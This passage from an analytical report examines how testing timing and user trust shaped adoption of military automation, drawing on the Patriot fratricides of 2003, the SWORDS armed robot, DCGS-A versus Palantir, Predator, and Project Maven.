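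Over-trust was still the complaint in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air-defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the shootdowns. Hawley quotes his concern about operators' "absolute trust in automation" and their lack of vigilance. Vane did not complain that crews were refusing to use Patriot. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

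Pilots did not operate Patriot, but they flew where it might shoot at them. Ding reports that they feared airspace in which Patriot was tracking aircraft, because its radars locked on to them so often. A pilot cannot switch off a battery on the ground, so this fear could not lead to disuse in the ordinary sense. It could affect how Patriot was used only if someone with authority over the battery shared it.

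The US Air Force, which controls the operations of Army Patriot units in a campaign, had that authority. After the second shootdown, it barred the units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controller specifically authorised the shot. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask, and says that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot did not fire again during the operation, but fortunately Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

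Use of Patriot fell sharply because another service, whose pilots were at risk, took the decision away from the crews. This differs from the usual argument, in which operators abandon a system that let them down. Trust still mattered, but it was the trust of the organisation that controlled Patriot's use.

In January 2017, nearly 14 years after the shootdowns, Hawley wrote that similar limits were still in place and that the Air Force retained authority over all Patriot shots. That arrangement may have changed since.

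The Army kept Patriot in service and upgraded it throughout those 14 years, so it would be wrong to count them as D, the months of adoption lost, in the earlier inequality. Freer use would not always have helped either, because there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile and a second opinion before firing was often sensible. Hawley does not explain why the restriction lasted so long. The Air Force may have continued to distrust Patriot, or it may have found central control useful for other reasons.

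The restriction could still have caused great harm. In a heavy missile attack, people may be unable to approve each shot in time. Hawley warns that operators who trust the automation too little, and supervise it too closely, could be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at once. Trusting Patriot too much and trusting it too little would then both be dangerous within the same hour.

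Air defences in the Gulf again mistook friend for foe in 2026. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* quotes a US Central Command statement that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six aircrew survived. The statement does not name the weapon, so the incident should not be counted as a Patriot failure.

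According to sources cited in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026), one of the pilots was on a mission over Iran about a month later when a surface-to-air missile hit the aircraft. The pilot's return to combat does not show that trust in an ally's air defences recovered. Hawley and Ding describe restrictions and fear after 2003, but neither reports measuring whether American or British pilots regained confidence in Patriot.

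### The repairs and their limits

Hawley's team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train and operate. Its main recommendations were that the Army give operators effective control over firing decisions and reconsider how much expertise they needed. The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) quote the board's advice to train crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

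The standby procedure led engineers to add a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement. It had the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, but Hawley writes that it avoided the drawbacks. The change suggests that distrust can be constructive. Units had improvised a second look because Patriot lacked a good way to provide one, and engineers then built one into the system.

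The Army also changed who took part in the decision to fire. It tried out a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post, similar to the combat information centre on a Navy cruiser. If it worked, the decision would no longer rest mainly with two people in a van. Adding people would improve the decision only if the centre gave a clearer picture of the airspace without using up the few seconds available. In 2017, Hawley reported that the Army had added further oversight to the chain of decision.

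Instructors now included incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was perhaps that the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. In this report's terms, the Army was trying to replace over-trust with calibrated trust.

But the Army had not substantially lengthened the training by 2017. It also kept moving people to other posts before they became proficient, although even basic competence at such work can take several years. Hawley's team and the air-defence school demonstrated a different kind of training, in which an operational unit repeatedly practised demanding cases under expert instructors, with good results. Units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the new teaching method, which the team considered more important.

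A 2006 test of PDB-6, new Patriot software written partly to correct the faults of 2003, showed that the repairs were incomplete. Hawley's team saw crews complete their training events without reaching the required performance, and simulated fratricides like the real ones in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The team nevertheless came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release on the promise that the problems would be fixed later.

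Army evaluators concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley's 2011 article quotes the head of DOT&E making much the same criticism after a later Patriot test. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

These results make the long restriction on Patriot easier to defend, since the Air Force would have had good reason to remain cautious while the system was still making the same kind of error in tests. Restoring the Air Force's trust without correcting those errors might have brought Patriot back into fuller use sooner, but it would also have put pilots at risk.

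### What earlier tests had shown

Tests and exercises had largely revealed the faults behind the Tornado shootdown before the war. The Defense Science Board wrote that the IFF system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and that the board "remains puzzled" why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had also revealed errors in how Patriot classified targets. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's finding that testers had identified the risk that Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operators' training.

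The F/A-18 shootdown is a less clear case. Ding accepts that ghost tracks would have been hard to discover during development, because they arose from several radars working near one another. A larger and more realistic exercise might have produced them. The confusion over the order to make the launchers ready would have been even harder to catch, since it involved a procedure units adopted during the war.

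For the Tornado, the inequality's d (the chance of finding the fault) was high, but f (the chance of acting on it) turned out to be zero. Another year of testing would probably have produced the same findings. For the F/A-18, d was lower and a better test might have helped, but prompt action on the known classification errors might also have made commanders slower to use automatic mode.

Part of the reason for inaction was that the Army assumed operators would catch the software's mistakes. Hawley writes that nobody verified during testing that they could. Testers concentrated on hardware and software and treated soldiers' performance as secondary. They often relied on questionnaires, although operators new to a system may not know enough to notice what they are missing. When a problem with operators did appear, people tended to dismiss it as a matter for later training, and mostly never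 returned to it.

Some of the tests were poor. If testers try new software with an unprepared crew, they cannot tell whether the crew or the software caused a bad result. They may then simplify the scenario so that the crew can finish it, which Hawley often saw in 2006. GAO uses the term "hollow test" for an event that meets the requirement to test but teaches nobody anything. A hollow test delays a programme as much as a useful test of the same length, with almost none of the benefit.

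The Army's procedures also made it easier to act on hardware faults than on poor training. When a test revealed a hardware fault, the programme manager had to submit a plan to correct it, and the Army's independent evaluator tracked progress. But the evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a plan from the commands responsible for training, so it could only tell them when a test showed that training was inadequate. This was a serious gap for a system like Patriot, in which much of the danger came from how the crew and the software interacted.

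### Tests that come too late

Hawley's broader criticism is that formal tests come too late. The Pentagon usually fixes detailed requirements first, then moves through development, testing and fielding in order, rarely returning to an earlier stage. Engineers call this the waterfall model. By the time ordinary operators try the system in a formal test, the programme has spent most of its money and settled most of the design. A manager under pressure to keep to schedule can correct a display or write a warning, but can hardly reconsider what the operator's job should be.

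Ding, a political scientist, builds a theory of military accidents on this problem. Many scholars explain such accidents with normal accidents theory, which holds that failures are inevitable in systems whose many parts interact quickly and unpredictably. Others study high-reliability organisations, such as the crews of nuclear submarines, which manage dangerous technology well through experience and learning from mistakes. Ding objects that both groups concentrate on what happens after a system is fielded. He traces accidents to the years when contractors wrote the software with little help from its future users.

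He describes three ways this causes harm, and Patriot's history contains an example of each. One is that developers may build an awkward interface. Hawley told him that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

Developers may also fail to anticipate how operators will use the system. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Its computer had been running for so long that a timing error had made its tracking inaccurate. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted anyone would run the computer that long without restarting it.

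Finally, a test may reveal a fault after fixing it has become too expensive. Ding places Patriot's problems identifying aircraft in this category. He also quotes an earlier GAO audit, which found that the Army went ahead with production although tests had "identified major problems".

Ding's account fits the Tornado shootdown well, but he relies heavily on Hawley for the Patriot case, so the two are not independent sources. He also concedes that normal accidents theory suits the F/A-18 shootdown better. Acquisition does not explain everything the Army did after 1991. Its leaders chose to shorten training and rely on automatic mode, and they could have chosen otherwise with the same software. Ding tests his theory on three accidents, including the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS McCain, and one success, the software that planned flights for the 2021 Kabul airlift. These cases make late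 user feedback a plausible cause of accidents, but they do not show how much it raises the accident rate.

If Hawley and Ding are right, when a test happens may matter more than how long it lasts. A few crews working with a prototype for two weeks, while engineers can still change the design, might achieve more than a six-month test at the end. Testing can't start too early, though, since Hawley admits that specialists in his field give better advice once a prototype exists. Hegseth also wants operators' feedback quickly, but crews can give it in a simulator, with false tracks and friendly aircraft on the screen, before anyone connects the software to a live missile.

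## Military systems that their users abandoned

After the shootdowns of 2003, the Army kept Patriot and the Air Force restricted it. Two Army systems of the following decade look more like failures that their users gave up on. SWORDS, an armed robot, went to Iraq in 2007 but never fired at an enemy. Some units that had DCGS-A, software for intelligence analysts, asked for a commercial product to use instead.

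Neither SWORDS nor DCGS-A was AI in today's sense. A soldier steered SWORDS and fired its gun by remote control, while DCGS-A collected intelligence reports and helped analysts combine them. But both were new and complicated, and people had to decide how much to depend on them.

### An armed robot behind sandbags

Foster-Miller, an American robot manufacturer, built SWORDS by mounting a machine gun on the Talon, a small robot that soldiers already used for bomb disposal. About 500 Talons were in Iraq and Afghanistan by 2006, so soldiers were familiar with the base robot. Supporters wanted to send SWORDS round corners and into buildings ahead of soldiers.

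The Army first tested the SWORDS robot quite widely. Dean and Zecca (2006) listed the results for a small-arms conference in *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)*. Testers chilled, heated, shook and dropped the robots, and drove them through rain, sand and shallow water. The Army required 300 hours of reliable operation, and two robots reached 527 and 584 hours. Radio interference sometimes cut off the operator's video, but the testers recorded no safety problem from it. Soldiers also tried SWORDS in live firing, mock urban fighting, checkpoint duty and an exercise against an opposing force. Some operators had trouble aiming and tracking targets until they got more training.

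The Army also asked for three safety changes. Engineers disabled firing on the move because the gun mount was not stabilised. They changed the firing controls so that the operator would know when the radio link was poor, and they added a switch to shut down a robot that had gone too far away.

Dean managed the project for Foster-Miller and Zecca for the Army, so both had reasons to present it well, and their slides leave out how the soldiers rated it. Even so, SWORDS was tested. In *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, Magnuson reports that Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, later said its developers had hurried to meet an urgent request and had not done thorough engineering. Fahey may also be right, since a hurried design can still pass the tests it is given.

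The Army approved SWORDS in June 2006 (*Battle Droids Roll Into Harm's Way*, Electronic Design, 2006), but the first three robots reached Iraq only in June 2007 (Shay, *Pandora's Box*, 2010). They stayed in fixed positions behind sandbags. Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller executive, told Magnuson that senior Army leaders were uneasy about the robots' safety. If a mobile weapon could not move, Quinn asked, "why not just put it on a tripod"? Shay quotes an Army official as saying that the 3rd Infantry Division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not used their guns in combat.

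The reports identify only senior people as having lost confidence in the robots. In *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, a column written almost a decade later, Magnuson says the commander on the battlefield ordered that the robots be kept still. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007) adds that the commander of the brigade with the robots asked for twenty more, and that the official plan was to use SWORDS as an armed sentry.

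If both accounts are right and concern the same commander, he restricted the robots and also wanted more of them. These positions are compatible, because an armed robot may be well worth having to guard a gate even if a commander would not let it drive around among his own soldiers. That would be calibrated trust, although to outsiders it would look much like rejection.

### When the gun moved

Fahey told a robotics conference in Pittsburgh in the spring of 2008 that the SWORDS turret had moved without a command. He said the gun had never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it". *Popular Mechanics* reported that the Army had pulled SWORDS out because it made people nervous. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* retold this as a largely joking story about a robot mutiny against American troops in Iraq.

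SWORDS had not been withdrawn. Fahey wrote in an email that it was still deployed, according to Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*. *Popular Mechanics* published a long update, and Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor* (2008) quotes the magazine's complaint that others had used the original article "to generate a false online rumor". But the magazine still wanted to know what the Army meant by "technical issues" and why SWORDS had lost its funding.

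Foster-Miller's spokeswoman counted three incidents in which a SWORDS robot moved unintentionally. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, a motor burnt out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. According to Gizmodo, she said that all three happened before SWORDS received its safety certification, and that the company had since doubled the soldering and added redundant circuits. Hambling (2013), in *Are Robot Warriors Finally Coming to the Battlefield?*, agrees that neither wiring fault was on a robot that went to Iraq.

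According to Magnuson's later column, a robot's chassis moved by itself at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before deployment. The accounts therefore differ on which part moved, and perhaps on the date, since the certification presumably came by June 2006 and the robots did not leave until a year later. Foster-Miller was defending its product, and Magnuson presents his version as a story the magazine had picked up. But neither places an unintended movement in Iraq, and Fahey's quoted remarks give no place or date.

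The SWORDS case is a problem for the argument from speed. If the company is right, testing did its job, because the faults appeared before certification and engineers corrected them. Confidence in the robot fell anyway. The inequality in "When a test saves more time than it costs" assumes that a fault found and fixed before fielding does no harm to trust, and that assumption seems to have been wrong for SWORDS. The people who had to authorise the robot's use knew that it had once moved by itself, and the repair, a double-soldered joint, may not have reassured them much.

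A demonstration also differs from a developmental test, which engineers run expecting to find faults, usually with no one else watching. Generals go to a demonstration expecting to see the system work. If a wire was going to come loose, it would have been far better for that to happen in front of engineers, and longer private testing beforehand would have made that more likely. To that extent, Magnuson's version supports the case for testing more than the company's does.

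### Fahey's 10 or 20 years

The estimate of 10 to 20 years used in the inequality for armed ground robots comes from Fahey's remark at the conference, which was reported in two versions. The Register, citing *Popular Mechanics*, quotes him as saying that once you have done something really bad, "it can take 10 or 20 years to try it again". In Magnuson's fuller version, Fahey explained that the system had to work properly because an accident "may prevent us from fielding an armed robot for about 10 to 20 years".

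The second version is a warning about something that had not happened yet, since SWORDS had hurt nobody. According to The Register, Fahey also seems to have expected another armed robot in the field within about a year, which would make little sense if he thought the 10 or 20 years had already begun. His figure is a guess, but it deserves some weight because he was an experienced official who knew how the Army reacts to accidents. In the reported remarks he did not derive it from any case, and what happened to SWORDS is not evidence for it.

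### What became of armed ground robots

The successor was MAARS, a heavier robot from the same company. According to *Combat Robot Ready for Limelight*, published by the military electronics association AFCEA, its designers addressed the weaknesses of SWORDS one by one. The gun had made SWORDS top-heavy, so they made MAARS wider, longer and lower. Its turret turned full circle, so an operator could point the gun away from bystanders.

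Army units tried MAARS in a series of experiments at Fort Benning, Georgia, in the autumn and winter of 2008, months after the controversy over SWORDS. Dean, speaking for the maker, said the robots got close enough to the opposing force at night to overhear its conversations. He said the opposing force sent out special teams to destroy the robots, and that the robots' operators "killed" every one of those teams. Lieutenant Colonel Matt England, who worked on requirements at Fort Benning, confirmed that the soldiers' feedback was positive. Dean also said that Army units were writing formal requests for the robot.

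England cautioned that this was not a rigorous assessment, and soldiers who borrow a robot for an exercise may like it more than soldiers who must rely on it. Still, there is little evidence here that operators distrusted the robots. SWORDS may have reduced senior officers' confidence, but soldiers were willing to try its successor within the year.

Even so, MAARS did not become a regular part of the force in the years these accounts cover. It had no program of record (the status that gives a system its own manager and a line in the budget). It performed well at another Army event in 2010. The Marine Corps held an exercise with it in California in the spring of 2013, but Hambling found no timetable for using it in action. Dean reported in *Armaments and Munitions for Unmanned Ground Vehicles* that in October 2013 four companies fired machine guns from robots at Fort Benning. Almost a decade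 after the SWORDS deployment, Magnuson wrote that the US military still had no armed ground robots in its inventory.

So a decade did pass, roughly as Fahey had warned. The difficulty is to say how much of it came from lost trust.

The Army had approved the purchase of 80 more SWORDS robots, but an Army spokesman said "limited funding in fiscal years 2006-2007" was holding them up, according to *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007). That was in August 2007, about eight months before Fahey's talk, so the bad publicity cannot have caused the shortage, though the earlier faults might have. If the Army had badly wanted the robots, it could probably have found the money, and the office responsible still had not asked for it when Magnuson reported on the robots behind their sandbags.

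Other armed robot projects ended or stalled without an accident. Hambling describes an anti-tank robot that the Army dropped in 1987 after members of Congress objected to arming robots. Rising costs ended work on a six-wheeled vehicle in 2009. By 2013 the Army had stopped most work on a third robot, an armed self-driving vehicle, while it looked for funds. Since these projects failed without an accident, the loose wire may have contributed little to the end of SWORDS.

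Some reasons to refuse armed robots would have remained however reliable the robots became. England pointed out that in an infantry squad of nine, the soldier steering the robot cannot use his or her own weapon. The others might have to protect the robot with covering fire, or go out under fire to recover its machine gun when it broke down. He worried that such robots might put more lives in danger than they saved. Forces News' *MAARS Mission* reports that commanders were concerned that the robot's bullets could travel beyond the range of its sensors. Shay, an Army lieutenant colonel, argued that commanders should not use armed ground robots in Iraq or Afghanistan at all. She thought that they made breaches of the laws of war more likely, would work against a campaign that depended on winning over the population, and conflicted with soldiers' professional ethic.

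Adjusting the inequality for this requires an invented number, because nobody knows how much of an absence distrust explains. If distrust accounts for a quarter of a ten-year absence, and cost, tactics and law account for the rest, then D, the months of adoption lost to the failure, is 30 instead of 120. With the same chances as before, the longest test that still saves time falls from 14.4 months to 3.6. Quinn described one way the causes affected each other. The Army had not worked out tactics for armed robots, and it could not do so until it had enough robots to train with. Caution kept the number of robots small, which gave everyone another reason to be cautious.

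### The intelligence software that units tried to replace

The Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A) is the better example of a system that users chose to abandon. It was meant to unite sixteen older programs so that an analyst could search reports, images and intercepted signals in one place and combine ("fuse") them into a single picture of the enemy. The Army used a version in combat as a "quick-reaction capability" before the system had passed its main operational test.

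Soldiers in the field began asking for Palantir, a commercial program for similar work. In December 2012, Major General Harold Greene told reporters that the Army had received 13 such requests over the previous few years and had fielded Palantir in nine cases, according to Nextgov's *Army greenlights controversial intelligence system* (2012). In the other four, he said, the unit had gone to Iraq instead of Afghanistan or had asked too late. Greene acknowledged there was "probably a reason" for the requests. Users had praised Palantir as easy to use, and the top-secret part of DCGS-A had been unreliable.

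Another general, Stephen Fogarty, treated it as a matter of taste, like preferring an Apple product to an Android phone, and noted that some soldiers ran both systems at once. Colonel Dave Pendall, who had been a division's intelligence officer in Afghanistan, said that DCGS-A had met his requirements (The Washington Times, 2012). Thirteen requests over several years are not a reliable count of dissatisfied units, because a unit that disliked DCGS-A might have put up with it to avoid the paperwork, and one that liked it well enough might still have wanted Palantir too.

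How much of this was lost trust is unclear. An analyst whose server keeps restarting has good reason to expect less of it, which is distrust as this reference uses the word. But a person can trust a program completely and still prefer another that gives the same answer with less effort. The Washington Times (2013) cites GAO's finding that DCGS-A needed 80 hours of basic training and could be difficult to operate. In Gao and Lee's model, people weigh their trust in automation against their confidence in doing the job by hand. DCGS-A's users could also weigh it against a rival program, so even a modest disappointment was enough to make some of them switch.

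### A door in the laboratory and barbed wire in the field

The tests of DCGS-A are worth following closely, because two tests of the same software within a year gave very different results.

The first test took place in a laboratory at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, in August and September 2011. Operators could carry out all their key missions, according to DOT&E's *DCGS-A* (2012), although they had to do some of the fusion by hand. The software suffered an essential failure every 3.8 hours on average, against a requirement of 160 hours. DOT&E nonetheless judged it mature enough to enter production in preparation for the operational test, and recommended improving reliability and training.

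A brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division then used DCGS-A in the field at Fort Stewart, Georgia, in May and June 2012. This time DOT&E found that the system was not effective, not suitable and not able to survive a cyberattack. Reboots or failures still interrupted operators about every eight hours and often destroyed their work. The largest problem was a new one caused by the floor plan.

The program's fusion tools were in a top-secret area, while most of the information they needed was classified only as secret and was kept outside it. A single secured door connected the two areas in the laboratory, but in the field they were separated by barbed wire, with guards at the entrance. Analysts who needed to work together all day had to pass through a checkpoint or send their data through a security filter. Specialists who ran human sources had half their tools on each side. DOT&E concluded that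 this "severely degraded" the brigade's ability to produce one picture of the enemy.

More time in that laboratory would not have exposed the problem, because the laboratory had the wrong door. In the terms of the inequality, d (the chance that the test finds the fault) depended much more on where the test took place than on how long it took. DOT&E adds that in 2011 weak training and procedures had taken up so much of the testers' attention that they could not evaluate a mission from beginning to end. When a system arrives with obvious faults, testers use up their limited attention on those.

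The Army's response came closer than anything else in these cases to what defenders of testing promise. DOT&E reported its findings in October 2012. The Army removed the top-secret part, corrected the critical security faults, and got approval for full deployment on 14 December. DOT&E had judged the reduced version at least as good as the systems then in use. The process took about seven months from the start of the field test to approval, and it kept the Army from sending the wider force a version that its own analysts could hardly work with.

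The gain was smaller than it sounds because the Army removed the difficult part of the system and promised it for a later release. The test also came after years of use in combat, when units had already asked for Palantir. A field exercise with guards and barbed wire before the first deployment might have kept some of those users, but by the summer of 2012 a test could only confirm their complaints.

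### Passing the test without winning the users

DOT&E (2015) judged the second release operationally effective, with adequate training and availability. DOT&E (2016) rated it suitable as well, but still not secure, because of weaknesses in the Army's network. Yet users in the 2015 evaluation rated its usability as "low-marginal".

In its full report on that follow-on test, DOT&E noted that the unit had received intensive training built around realistic scenarios, and recommended that the Army give the same training to every unit with the system. The good result would not apply to units that got less. Patriot crews had much the same problem, since the Army improved their software faster than their training.

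In April 2012 the Army's test command produced a 50-page report that praised Palantir and criticised DCGS-A as slow to process data, but soon withdrew it, according to The Washington Times (2012). Representative Duncan Hunter, a former Marine officer, suspected that officials were protecting their own programme. Inside Defense reported that an Army investigation cleared the service of wrongdoing over the report. A year later DOT&E and the Army still had not agreed on how to compare DCGS-A with commercial tools, according to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2013).

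The units that wanted Palantir chose it before anyone had run an agreed comparison, relying on their own experience and on what they heard from other units. This supports the case for fielding systems first and letting users choose, since the users reached a judgement years before the testers could. But relying on users alone can miss problems that fall on others. Greene objected that Palantir kept its work in a proprietary format, so another unit could not check how an analyst had reached a conclusion. This will matter to the next unit to take over the area, even if an analyst who wants an answer by the evening may not care about it.

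The Army later chose Palantir's software for a part of the system called Capability Drop 2. DOT&E refused to approve the plan for its operational test in October 2022, because the Army could not collect and analyse the data properly. The Army went ahead with a less formal test, which DOT&E considered inadequate for measuring performance. According to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2023), the Army then made the software available to users without formally fielding it. Users could therefore start work with it before the Army had finished deciding whether to field it, whereas SWORDS had been fielded but hardly used.

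### Equipment that a crew cannot leave

Analysts could turn to Palantir because it existed and did similar work. A warship's crew usually has to use the equipment on board, so poor equipment may cause an accident long before the crew stops using it.

On 21 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both jets came from the aircraft carrier the cruiser was sailing with. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes the Navy's 152-page investigation, which found that the accident was entirely avoidable. The investigators blamed a quick series of mistakes that night, but also a pattern of miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment that had begun well before it.

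As with Patriot in 2003, weaknesses in equipment and training remained when crews had to operate in crowded airspace. This is weak evidence about adoption, because a ship under threat has to defend itself with the systems it has, whatever its crew thinks of them.

Ten sailors died when the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker in 2017. *Machine Failing* recounts that the Navy at first blamed the crew and reported that the ship's navigation software had performed flawlessly. Later investigations found fault with the software. The Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation "without considering the effect to operators" who had trained on older equipment.

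A developmental test against the specification would probably have missed this fault, however long the test lasted. Like DCGS-A, the ship's software needed a realistic operational test, because both faults were in how the software interacted with the people around it.

### Why these cases cannot settle the matter

People remember SWORDS because a robot armed with a machine gun moved when it should not have, and DCGS-A because a congressman and supporters of a rival company kept it in the news. Programs that were fielded after a short test and worked get little attention. Anyone who starts from famous failures and looks back for missing tests will probably find some, because almost every program leaves some test undone.

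Such cases therefore cannot provide an estimate of p, the chance that a system fielded without the test will fail in a way that breaks its users' trust. Estimating p would require listing every system that an armed force fielded early in some period, including the unremarkable ones, and counting how many their users abandoned. The comparison also needs systems that users abandoned despite thorough testing. DCGS-A partly belongs in that group, since its later releases passed their tests and users still rated them poorly.

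The Army tested both SWORDS and DCGS-A, so they do not show what happens when a force skips testing. They are better evidence about how the kind of test matters. SWORDS ran reliably for hundreds of hours, but commanders still worried that the robot might move by itself. The laboratory test of DCGS-A was too easy to properly test what would matter most in the field.

A fair count also has to include systems that reached their users early and with serious faults, but stayed in use. The Predator drone and Maven are likely examples.

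## Systems fielded early that users kept

The US military sent the Predator drone to war in July 1995, while it was still a demonstration model, and had lost three of the aircraft by November. In September 2001 the Pentagon's chief tester judged it unfit for the missions the Air Force had planned for it. Commanders then sent it to Afghanistan among the first American forces. Users therefore don't always give up on systems that fail in their hands. The histories of Predator and, more recently, Maven are probably the strongest evidence against the argument that testing speeds adoption.

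### Predator's losses

Predator is a slow, propeller-driven aircraft that a crew flies from a ground station. It can stay up for about 24 hours and sends back live video. The Pentagon ran it from 1994 to 1996 as a technology demonstration to find out whether commanders had a use for it before the services committed to buying it.

The Predator was first deployed over Bosnia. The 1995 Blog's *Predator drone down over Bosnia 20 years ago* (2015), drawing on a book by Richard Whittle, describes the loss of two Predators, half of those over Bosnia. On 11 August 1995, Serb troops shot down one that was flying low over a convoy. On 14 August, another's engine quit, and its operator dived it into a mountain so that the Serbs would find only fragments. *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Combat, 1991-2003* (Haulman, 2003), a study by an Air Force historian, counts three losses by November.

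The losses went on for years. In December 1998 commanders withdrew Predators from Hungary because ice was forming on the wings. Haulman counts four lost in the 1999 war over Kosovo, and by early 2002 crashes had destroyed 23 of the 65 Predators built.

Demand for Predator grew anyway. The command representing users in the demonstration decided that Predator was useful enough to justify building more, and the Air Force kept the leftover demonstration aircraft on operations almost continuously. FAS's *Predator Highlights*, an Air Force briefing, lists three Predator systems, each with four aircraft and a ground station, supporting the Kosovo war. It also notes that operational testing could not start before mid-2000. By the time DOT&E reported on that test, the Air Force had already bought all 12 planned systems.

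### What the testers found and what the users saw

Predator underwent its operational test in Nevada in October 2000. DOT&E's report, issued in September 2001, found it "not operationally effective or suitable", wording that DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) repeated. "Effective" here means able to carry out the mission, and "suitable" means reliable and maintainable enough for units to keep it operating.

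The aircraft's target locations were off by about twice as much as the Air Force allowed. It needed preventive maintenance every 19.4 hours on average, although the plan called for flights of at least 20 hours. The Air Force wanted it to watch an area 400 nautical miles away 75% of the time, but the test data suggested it could do so about 60% of the time at best. Rain alone could spoil several kinds of mission.

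Users in Afghanistan had a different impression. An Air Force general said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002) that he found the report interesting because Predator was "working well with us". The most popular use was with AC-130 gunships. Their crews could study a target on Predator's video on the way, then open fire on arrival instead of first making a pass or two to orient themselves. Satellites and spy planes, by contrast, typically supplied pictures that were days old.

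The testers and the commanders could both be right, because they were judging Predator for different jobs. The testers compared it with the Air Force's written requirements, which included continuous coverage at long range in less than ideal weather. Commanders mostly used it for what it did well. DOT&E gave much the same explanation, saying that units in the field flew Predator well within its known limits and that operators had found workarounds that were "somewhat effective but often cumbersome". The Air Force's test centre saw the same faults and still called the system effective, with limitations.

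Bad weather and restrictions on the test range cut flying to nearly half of what the testers had planned. DOT&E also acknowledged that nobody had asked for feedback from the aircrews and planners who would use the pictures. A test like this can show fairly well that a system falls short of its specification without showing why people want it.

Much of the users' trust in Predator looks calibrated, since they knew it was a fair-weather aircraft and mostly treated it as one. Predator failed often, but p in the earlier inequality (the chance of a failure that breaks users' trust) was close to zero, so testing first would have prevented almost no loss of adoption. Waiting for the test would have left commanders without Predator over Bosnia, Kosovo or Iraq for the 63 months from its first deployment to October 2000, when it would have failed the test.

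### Why commanders accepted the crashes

No pilot died in any of these crashes. A Predator cost about $2.5 million, so all 23 lost aircraft cost less than $60 million, and the Air Force bought seven or eight spares a year because it expected to lose some. A Pentagon briefing on the FAS website calls such drones "attritable", meaning that a force can afford to lose them, especially when the alternative is to lose an aircrew. Haulman's rule for commanders is "More willing to lose is more willing to use", and they sent drones low over enemy guns because they would not send people there.

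However, users who tolerate a fault also reduce the pressure to fix it. Ice and bad weather brought down at least three more Predators in the first five months of the Afghan war, Haulman reports, three years after ice had driven Predators out of Hungary. Engineers had developed a de-icing system, but its weight meant fewer sensors or a shorter flight, and the Air Force did not say whether the lost aircraft carried it. The operational test found many faults that assessments between 1995 and 2000 had already identified. John Pike, a military analyst, told AccessWDUN that the Air Force thought Predator "worth trying to fix, as opposed to just giving up on it". The case for fielding first depends on complaints from the field leading to repairs, but with Predator they often led to workarounds instead.

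Other drones had histories like Predator's. The Air Force sent Global Hawk, a larger high-altitude drone, to the Afghan war well before it planned to form the first squadron. One of the first five had already crashed in a test flight, and two more crashed during the campaign. A general told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "It is magnificent." By 1998, the Navy and Marine Corps' Pioneer had a peacetime loss rate 17 times that of crewed aircraft, but it was still flying over Iraq in 2003. Several of these drones reached the battlefield without extensive testing, so a single lucky programme cannot explain the pattern. But none of them carried a crew, which limits how far the pattern applies to a missile battery or an armed robot among infantry.

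### Maven's first users

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to analyse the drone video and satellite images that its analysts had no time to review. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir became the main contractor. The name now refers to both a set of algorithms that recognise objects in imagery and the Maven Smart System. The system is a map-based program that combines the algorithms' findings with other intelligence and passes targets from the analysts who spot them to the units that fire on them.

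*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) gives the fullest account of how soldiers adopted the program. Probasco's team interviewed officers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, used the program and developed it in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Each series of exercises began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

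One soldier summed up the early mood as "This s--- don't work". Developers then worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback, timed to match the exercises. Palantir's engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them the program and noted what annoyed them, and some went along on deployments. When soldiers noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved it.

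Probasco reports that experience overcame operators' first doubts, and that they later switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall, which is a good example of calibrated trust. Switching one off also had little downside, since a soldier could presumably go on using the map, the other data and the approval process. Researchers have separately tested whether people are more willing to use an aid they can adjust. *Machine Failing* reports that the crew of the destroyer USS John McCain also switched off part of a system they disliked, regularly disabling the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. But they had no developer next to them, and the Navy surveyed its crews about the controls only after the collision.

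### Sixty per cent

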